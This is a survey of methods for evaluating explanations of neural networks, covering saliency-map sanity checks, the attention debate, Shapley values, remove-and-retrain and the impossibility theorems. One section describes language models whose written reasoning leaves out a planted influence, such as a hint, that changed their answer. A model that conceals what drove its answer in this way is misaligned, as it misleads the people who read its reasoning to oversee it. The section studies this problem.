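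A reader can check an explanation of a short rule list against the rules, but can't check an explanation of a neural network this way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noted in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that researchers designing explanations for image classifiers often relied on visual appeal, and they investigated how misleading this could be.

### How a gradient becomes a picture

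An image classifier gives each class a score. To draw a basic saliency map, a researcher picks a class, usually the one the network predicted, and computes the gradient of its score S with respect to every pixel of the image x, written ∂S/∂x. This computation, called backpropagation, starts at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights on the way. In many networks, a function called ReLU keeps a neuron's total if it is positive and sets it to zero if it is negative, so a neuron with a negative total passes nothing back.

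Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values 3 and 1. One neuron computes 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and another computes 3 + 1 = 4. The class score is three times the first activation minus twice the second, or 7. The gradient is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 for the first pixel and 3 × (−1) − 2 × 1 = −5 for the second, so brightening the first would raise the score and brightening the second would lower it. Many saliency maps show only the absolute values, 4 and 5, so both pixels look like evidence for the class.

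Researchers have proposed several variations:

- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives 12 and −5 here.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. The results add up to the difference between the two images' scores. Here they are again 12 and −5, which add up to 7.
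- Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on their way back through each ReLU. In the example it drops the second neuron's −2, which leaves 6 and −3. Its maps tend to look cleaner.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose neurons still correspond to regions of the image, to produce a coarse map of the regions that raise the score. Guided GradCAM multiplies this by the guided backpropagation map.
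- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

### The sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues, who included the workshop organiser Been Kim, asked whether a saliency map would change if the network had learned something else, or nothing at all. A map that would stay the same cannot show what the network has learned.

In one check, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and redrew the map after each layer until nothing learned was left. For Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 stages. They also randomised each layer on its own while keeping the others as trained, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

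In the other check, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten zero might be labelled "seven", and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of these labels. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They reasoned that if a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanation stayed the same, it could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

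They compared maps by eye and with several scores. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it on both signed and absolute values. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a score based on the outlines in each map. To calibrate the scores, they compared real maps with random noise, and all the scores were close to zero.

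The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights. The guided backpropagation maps did change when the researchers shuffled the labels, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

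Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, a person could still make out the bird in the map of a bird photograph, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. But the signs changed so much that the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking at the pictures would probably have missed this change.

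### The edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where an image changes sharply, using no training data and no model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" may think the outline shows why the network chose that label.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a very small network to show how an explanation can look convincing and still be false to the model. The network slides a filter of three by three weights across a grey image, applies ReLU to each weighted total, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which of the nine totals that include that pixel are positive. Across a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, and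 the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. The paper suggests that something similar might happen in deeper networks. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have an additional problem, because a white digit on a black background still looks like a digit when each pixel is multiplied by a random number.

When a method fails one of these checks, its maps for that network and those images barely depended on what the researchers had randomised. They are therefore unreliable for finding faults in the learned weights. The highlighted pixels may still have been relevant, and the maps might even be informative about the network's architecture, since random networks also respond to images in structured ways. Passing a check shows much less, because a program that drew a different random pattern for every set of weights would pass both checks without explaining anything.

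### Replies to the sanity checks

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an early version of their work, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights and networks with learned weights produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied with a note defending integrated gradients, a method they had introduced with a colleague. They attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis, ignoring the signs of the scores and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the network has learned. They showed that two lists of random positive numbers with zeros in the same half of their positions already have a rank correlation above 0.8.

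When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute values dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Two copies of one image multiplied by different random numbers have about the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining correlation came from the image, not the network. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They said they had not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy, and agreed that researchers needed to draw the maps more carefully because people look at the pictures, not the numbers. The later paper reported results both with and without signs, so by then the two sides mostly agreed about this method.

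Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. In a picture of only a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. The map for a random network may correctly highlight it too, because the picture contains nothing else. The similarity between the maps would then come from the task, not from a defect in the method.

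They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use something that a random one would not. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify whichever one belonged to a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, while their maps for random networks looked different.

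This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, although the evidence consists of example maps. It is less useful to someone debugging the network that estimates children's ages. An X-ray of bones, like the digits, has one obvious thing to highlight, so the map may be correct for both the trained and the random network. But the user still can't tell from the map which network produced it.

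Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation check but did better than the plain gradient at finding the regions whose blurring most reduced the network's score. They attributed the conflicting results partly to noise. SSIM, the check's similarity measure, depends on how two patches vary together. For unrelated noise this is zero on average, so a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible result on the check. Gradients in ReLU networks often resemble noise, which helps them pass.

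Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because much of the network stays the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, such as the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group contributes more to a neuron's positive total under random weights at most about 3% of the time.

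They accepted that changing a model's parameters should affect its explanation. They concluded that the check can show whether randomisation has any effect, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

The original warning about visual inspection still holds after all three replies, and two of them strengthen it by showing how easily images and measures can mislead. The list of which methods passed and failed is much less reliable. Researchers still sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the weight randomisation using absolute values, finds that the maps change a lot, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check can't support that inference, because random noise would have changed even more.

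### Should similar inputs have similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested explanations by changing the input instead of the network. In their paper for the third WHI, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), they argued that an explanation should stay roughly the same when a slight change to the input barely changes the prediction. Otherwise, the explanation holds only at a single point and tells people little about the model.

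To measure this, they searched the neighbourhood of an input x for the input x′ that maximises ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Here f gives the explanation as a list of scores. Suppose the inputs for two loan applicants are 0.1 apart. A method gives debt and income the scores 0.5 and 0.2 for one applicant, and 0.2 and 0.6 for the other. The explanations are 0.5 apart, so the ratio is 5. For data made up of categories, where tiny changes make no sense, the researchers compared only cases in the dataset. They said that no value of the ratio is ideal in general and used it only to compare methods.

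They examined LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, and found that small changes to the input affected the explanations from all of them. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier with two inputs, but their explanations of a small neural network varied a lot between neighbouring points. LIME was the least stable on handwritten digits, probably because it scores whole patches of the image at once. A barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient saliency map looked very different.

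An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If a model outputs the absolute value of its input, its gradient is −1 at −0.01 and 1 at 0.01. Both gradients are exactly right, yet the gradient changes by 2 while the input changes by 0.02, which gives a ratio of 100. A method that gave every input the same score would have a perfect ratio of 0 and would be useless. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish a defect in the explanation from a sharp bend in the model.

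Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this question themselves. They imagined an image classifier that relies partly on background noise and uses it differently from one image to the next. They thought an engineer tracing an output back to its causes should see the noise in the explanation, but someone trying to learn about the subject of the photographs should see only what the model uses consistently. They thought this second explanation would need to be more stable than the model.

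A designer can choose between these aims. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the scores from SmoothGrad and a version of LIME can change between nearby inputs. The limit rises with the model's steepest gradient and halves when the noise doubles. If SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the absolute-value model, the scores at the two points become about −0.08 and 0.08, and the ratio falls from 100 to 8. The new scores summarise the neighbourhood fairly well but describe the slope at either point poorly. A designer can also change the model. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained networks to have stable explanations and found that more stability reduced accuracy somewhat.

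### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers working on language had their own version of the saliency map. An attention layer gives every word in a text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies its internal representation of each word by that word's weight and sums the results before making its prediction. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as the reason for the prediction.

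Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read text in both directions, using film reviews, news, medical records and other texts.

The attention weights agreed only modestly with the gradients. The average rank correlation was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a task that separated posts about hockey from posts about baseball. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the two agreed more closely, at about 0.65 on both tasks. The weights also agreed weakly with how much the output changed when Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time.

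Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" in "what a waste of time". They found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they often found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. Patients whom the network had identified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words in their records were decisive.

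They suspected the recurrent network was responsible, because its representation of each word also contains information about the surrounding words. If "was", "waste" and "time" all carry the same strong negative signal by the time attention operates, any set of weights over them gives the same average. A weight on "was" may then be a weight on information that came from "waste".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had searched automatically for new weights for each text separately, but had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand for a unique explanation, because a second explanation does not make the first false. They proposed four tests, most of which report F1, a score from 0 to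 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

The simplest test gives every word the same attention weight. On the hockey and baseball posts, this lowered F1 only from 0.942 to 0.934, so the network hardly needed attention there, and altering the weights on such data proves nothing. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the weights that Jain and Wallace had constructed look less remarkable.

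For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original network's attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. On the diabetes records, this model had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned for itself, and 0.753 with the original network's weights. They concluded that the weights are not arbitrary. But the test measures whether the weights pick out words that help predict the diagnosis, so it is weaker evidence that the original network relied on those words.

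In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, the new network had considerably different weights and an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The differences in weights were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the new weights were usually poor guides for the simpler model. Still, the test confirmed that alternative weights exist, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned researchers against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They thought attention could still be useful to people who wanted only a plausible explanation.

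Current language models use attention in every layer, and the weights remain hard to interpret. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a particular word and recorded its attention as it wrote. In the hardest cases, the average share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The share on the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These averages could not be used to tell whether the model would follow the instruction. The paper cautions that attention weights show where a model routes information, not whether it uses that information.

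### What would make an explanation faithful?

Jain and Wallace had no correct explanation to compare the weights with, and they acknowledged that gradients were not one either. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers in this position had been relying on three assumptions, usually without stating them:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
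2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for such inputs.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Only then can a heat map of scores be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without defending them, and all three have counterexamples. The first fails when one program computes 3 × 4 by multiplying and another by adding 4 three times, because their outputs always match but faithful explanations of them should differ. This weakens the case against attention, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's new network may have reached the same predictions by a different computation, which its weights may describe correctly. The absolute-value model is a counterexample to the second assumption if "reasoning" means the local slope.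 The sentence "This is not bad" is a counterexample to the third, since the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that people's opinions of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot show that it is faithful to the model, because anyone who knew enough to judge that would not need the explanation. Human labels for what the model should have noticed cannot show it either, since a faithful explanation of a mistake will look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also told researchers to test models described as interpretable by design, as Rudin's are, in the same way as separate explanations. Attention had also been considered interpretable before researchers disputed its faithfulness. The warning applies less to a short rule list, because the list is itself the explanation.

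An explanation can help people perform better and still be false to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions even though every highlight was false. The system would have a good δ and do well in an application-grounded evaluation, so a researcher who claims that an explanation is faithful needs a separate test.

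Jacovi and Goldberg thought that the search for counterexamples had become unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ. They called for measures of how faithful an explanation is, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. Measures for regions of the input would help answer Rudin's objection, since a prisoner gains little from learning that a method is faithful in 90% of cases but could use a reliable estimate for cases like his own. They left it to others to define such a measure.

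### When the model writes its own explanation

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It reads like an explanation, and people can follow it without training. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed an earlier setup in which a separate component learns from human examples to write a justification for a model's decision. They expected such text to be plausible but saw no guarantee that it would be faithful.

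Unlike a saliency map, a model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the model produces the reasoning first and then takes it as input. But the text may not describe everything that affected the answer. The computation that chooses each word happens inside the network, and nothing guarantees that the words describe it. Reading the text carefully, like looking at a saliency map, therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is true to the model.

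Researchers can adapt the earlier tests by, for example, deleting or altering a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using that step. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the step, or it may have worked out the missing part again without writing it down.

Another way is to plant an influence. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when someone adds that a professor favours C. If its reasoning argues for C on the merits and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer. If the answer switches on 100 such questions and the reasoning mentions the professor on 40 of them, that 40% rate is the kind of graded measure Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, but it covers only one sort of influence.

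The result also depends on the definition of faithfulness. Every sentence in the argument for C might be true, and might even have contributed to the answer, but the argument would still fail Weller's test, which requires the whole truth. Only this stricter definition is useful to someone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a model is hiding something. It is also harder to test, because experimenters can plant only the influences they have thought of.

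## What can an explanation of a prediction be checked against?

An experimenter who plants an influence on a model's predictions knows something that a good explanation should mention. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model trained on ordinary data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew which inputs mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate their importance. The sanity checks avoided this problem by testing only whether a saliency map changes when the network does.

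*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: the features responsible for the correct label, and the features that influence the model's prediction. The classifier that told wolves from huskies based its predictions on the snow, although the correct label depended on the animal. People who judge an explanation map by eye check it against the animal. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), methods that do well on tests against the model often miss the words that readers have marked as evidence in a text. This may be only because the model and the readers relied on different words.

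Another way to check an explanation is against the model itself, by deleting a feature and seeing whether the output changes. But the result depends on which other features are present and on what replaces the deleted one.

### Deletion and Shapley values

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant owns a house or has a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. One applicant has both. The model would still approve them without the house, so deletion gives the house a score of 0. The guarantor scores 0 for the same reason. A reader could conclude from these scores that neither feature mattered, although the model would reject an applicant with neither.

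Shapley values, as in the bookseller's case, average each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added, here starting from an applicant with neither. Whichever of the house and the guarantor is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half, and the halves add up to the difference of 1.

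Both sets of scores are correct. Deletion shows whether the decision would change if the applicant lost one feature and kept the other. Shapley values divide the difference in the model's output between this applicant and one who has neither feature. If the model required both a house and a guarantor, each deletion would reverse the decision and score 1, but the Shapley values would still be one half each. An applicant who is about to lose a guarantor therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether the loan is at risk. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds another candidate for ground truth, the smallest sets of features that are enough to produce the prediction. Under the "or" rule, the house and the guarantor are each enough alone, while the "and" rule requires both.

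Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used Shapley values to explain single predictions years before the workshops. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up scores, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. If that proof settled which explanation is correct, other methods could be checked against Shapley values.

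However, an absent feature needs a substitute value, unlike a player who stays out of a game, as Mittelstadt and colleagues noted of pixels and salaries. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways of choosing that value. In the lender example, it was "no". Suppose instead that the missing values are drawn at random from a population in which half the people own a house and, independently, half have a guarantor. The model approves three quarters of this population, so only one quarter remains to divide between the two features, and each gets one eighth.

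Another version fills in the missing values using what the known features imply about them. For example, a model might use only house ownership, in a population where half the people own a house and exactly those people have guarantors. Learning that an applicant has a guarantor then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, just as learning that they own a house does. Each feature gets a Shapley value of one quarter, though the model never uses the guarantor. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that such choices give very different results and concluded that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. They proposed a version with its own uniqueness proof, but a user still has to choose the baseline input that represents absent features.

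### Remove and retrain

Deletion has another problem with images. The network may fail because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the photograph has lost important information. Hooker and colleagues found that greying out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the old network could not use it.

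Their benchmark, which they brought to the third WHI as "Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates", is therefore called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
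4. Compare the result with those for a random ranking and for an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images), Food 101 (75,750 pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 pictures of birds). The table shows the new networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed.

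| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

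The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues wrote that this held at every level of removal, but their full results contain small exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking on all three datasets. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image, usually did no better than a single map. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest left an accuracy of 83.14%, almost as high as with no pixels removed.

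Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

Some of the failures may come from the ranking rule. A pixel with a strongly negative score ranks last, so it stays in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which removes the sign, even the basic methods did slightly better than chance. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that negatively scored pixels on the object give the new network information about it, so a method that correctly finds the supporting evidence can still do badly. The shape of the greyed-out area can also reveal the answer,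 since a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a repair that fills the hole with noisy estimates to make its outline harder to detect.

Hooker and colleagues themselves raised a more basic objection that these repairs don't resolve, which is that the benchmark tests a different network from the one the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the benchmark as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a network diagnoses X-rays from a hospital's mark in one corner, and a code in another corner carries the same information. A correct explanation highlights the mark. When the mark is removed, the new network learns to use the code, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the correct explanation fails the test.

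Hooker and colleagues tested their benchmark on synthetic data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. When they removed these 12 without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the four informative features. They took this as evidence that retraining is necessary. But all 16 features contained the same source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to subtract that noise from the four. The original model would therefore have depended on the 12, as the test without retraining indicated. The test with retraining correctly showed which features carried information about the label, which is a different question from which features the original model used.

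### Objects of known importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoided retraining by controlling what the original network learned. For their benchmark, known as BIM or BAM, they pasted cutouts of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, at random places into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every kind of object appeared equally often in every kind of scene, so the object gave no clue to the scene.

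They checked that the networks had learned what they intended. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey reduced the scene network's accuracy to the level of guessing and did not reduce the object network's.

This doesn't show exactly how important a pasted dog is to either network, but it does show that the dog matters more to the object network. Yang and Kim therefore tested methods by comparison:

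- They subtracted the dog's average score for the scene network from its average score for the object network. The difference should be large.
- For the scene network, they counted how often the dog scored lower than the scenery that it covered. Random regions gave about 50%.
- They adjusted a dog-like patch until adding it hardly changed a network's output, then counted how often the score of that area changed by less than 10%.

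GradCAM did well on all three tests. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but showed little contrast between the two networks. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like patch a much higher score in over 80% of the images, although the patch had almost no effect on the output. Yang and Kim suspected that methods that multiply by the pixel's value, such as integrated gradients, respond to a patch simply because it is visible.

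They also varied how much the dog mattered by training ten scene networks on data where it appeared in one to ten of the scene types. When it appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy on those images from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its importance, while its edges stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps throughout.

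The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark but was among the best methods on two of Yang and Kim's tests. These results are compatible because Hooker and colleagues' benchmark ranks individual pixels by the information they hold about the label, while Yang and Kim's tests compare average scores for a region. Yang and Kim concluded that the choice of method should depend on the task.

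Their benchmark tests only for false alarms, and a method that passes may still fail on real photographs. The pasted objects also had some effect on the scene network. Removing them raised its confidence in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, presumably because they had hidden some of the scenery. Yang and Kim therefore counted only positive scores, since an explanation that marked the dog as evidence against "bedroom" could be right.

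Researchers still use this approach. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth for real images "fundamentally ill-defined" and instead places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. It assumes that the network uses the shapes, a reasonable assumption but a weaker basis than Yang and Kim's check.

### The impossibility theorems

Kim also co-authored a more general criticism, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The paper considers a user who wants to know what happens to the output when one feature changes near a particular input. The user might be a loan applicant deciding whether to reduce a debt, or an engineer checking whether a network responds to a watermark.

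The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

A feature can have the same score in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). In one model, the output equals the feature. In the other, the output is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. The score is 1 in both, but raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

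The main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in whatever way the user wants to test inside the neighbourhood and follow a simple bent line outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

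The user relies on the scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each measured on the model that makes it lowest. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the user can do no better than by tossing a coin. The proof generalises the example above. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because its behaviour further from the input can be chosen to produce that score.

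This result concerns the worst case, which a trained network may not be. Bilodeau and colleagues accepted that training might produce regularities that help these methods, so they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. The image results are less relevant to ordinary use, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read saliency maps by region.

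The theorems matter because people do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. In general, a zero score does not imply that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues obtained their ground truth by running the model, and they recommend that users do the same. Repeated runs can answer a question about a model's behaviour once it is stated exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is impractical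 for examining a whole photograph pixel by pixel.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models may then rely on different features, so a ranking of those features must either change from model to model or be wrong about some of the models. Leaving such features unranked avoids this problem.

### When methods disagree

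Without a ground truth, many users compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan: in one, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted against it.

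Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. They measured how many of the top features two methods shared, whether those features had the same rank and sign, and how well their full rankings matched. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

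Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In the earlier image with two pixels, the second pixel had the steeper gradient, but the first ranked higher once each gradient was multiplied by the pixel's value, and neither ranking is a mistake. Agreement between gradient × input and integrated gradients is weak confirmation of either, because the two calculations are so similar.

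Krishna and colleagues showed another group of practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule to choose between them, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

More recent tests also give mixed results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of many. The test used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit. SHAP distinguished the affected units from others fairly well when the edit inserted something (AUC 0.79), but barely better than chance when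 it removed something (AUC 0.52).

### What a user can infer

If the model is linear, every method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested describes its behaviour correctly. For other models, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but you can't tell from the gradient alone how small they must be. A SHAP or integrated-gradients score gives a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and a particular baseline, so the score means little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline. The score also doesn't show which way to change the feature.

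The scores can still suggest what to test, whether or not they are right. An engineer who sees a high score on a watermark can alter the watermark, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. A rejected applicant who receives only a list of scores can't run the model, so they can't check the scores.

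## Did mechanistic interpretability supply a definition?

Feature attributions relate a model's output to its input without describing the computation in between, which is what mechanistic interpretability studies. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the name to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. But anyone who claims to understand how a network works still has to say what counts as understanding it.

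### Features and circuits

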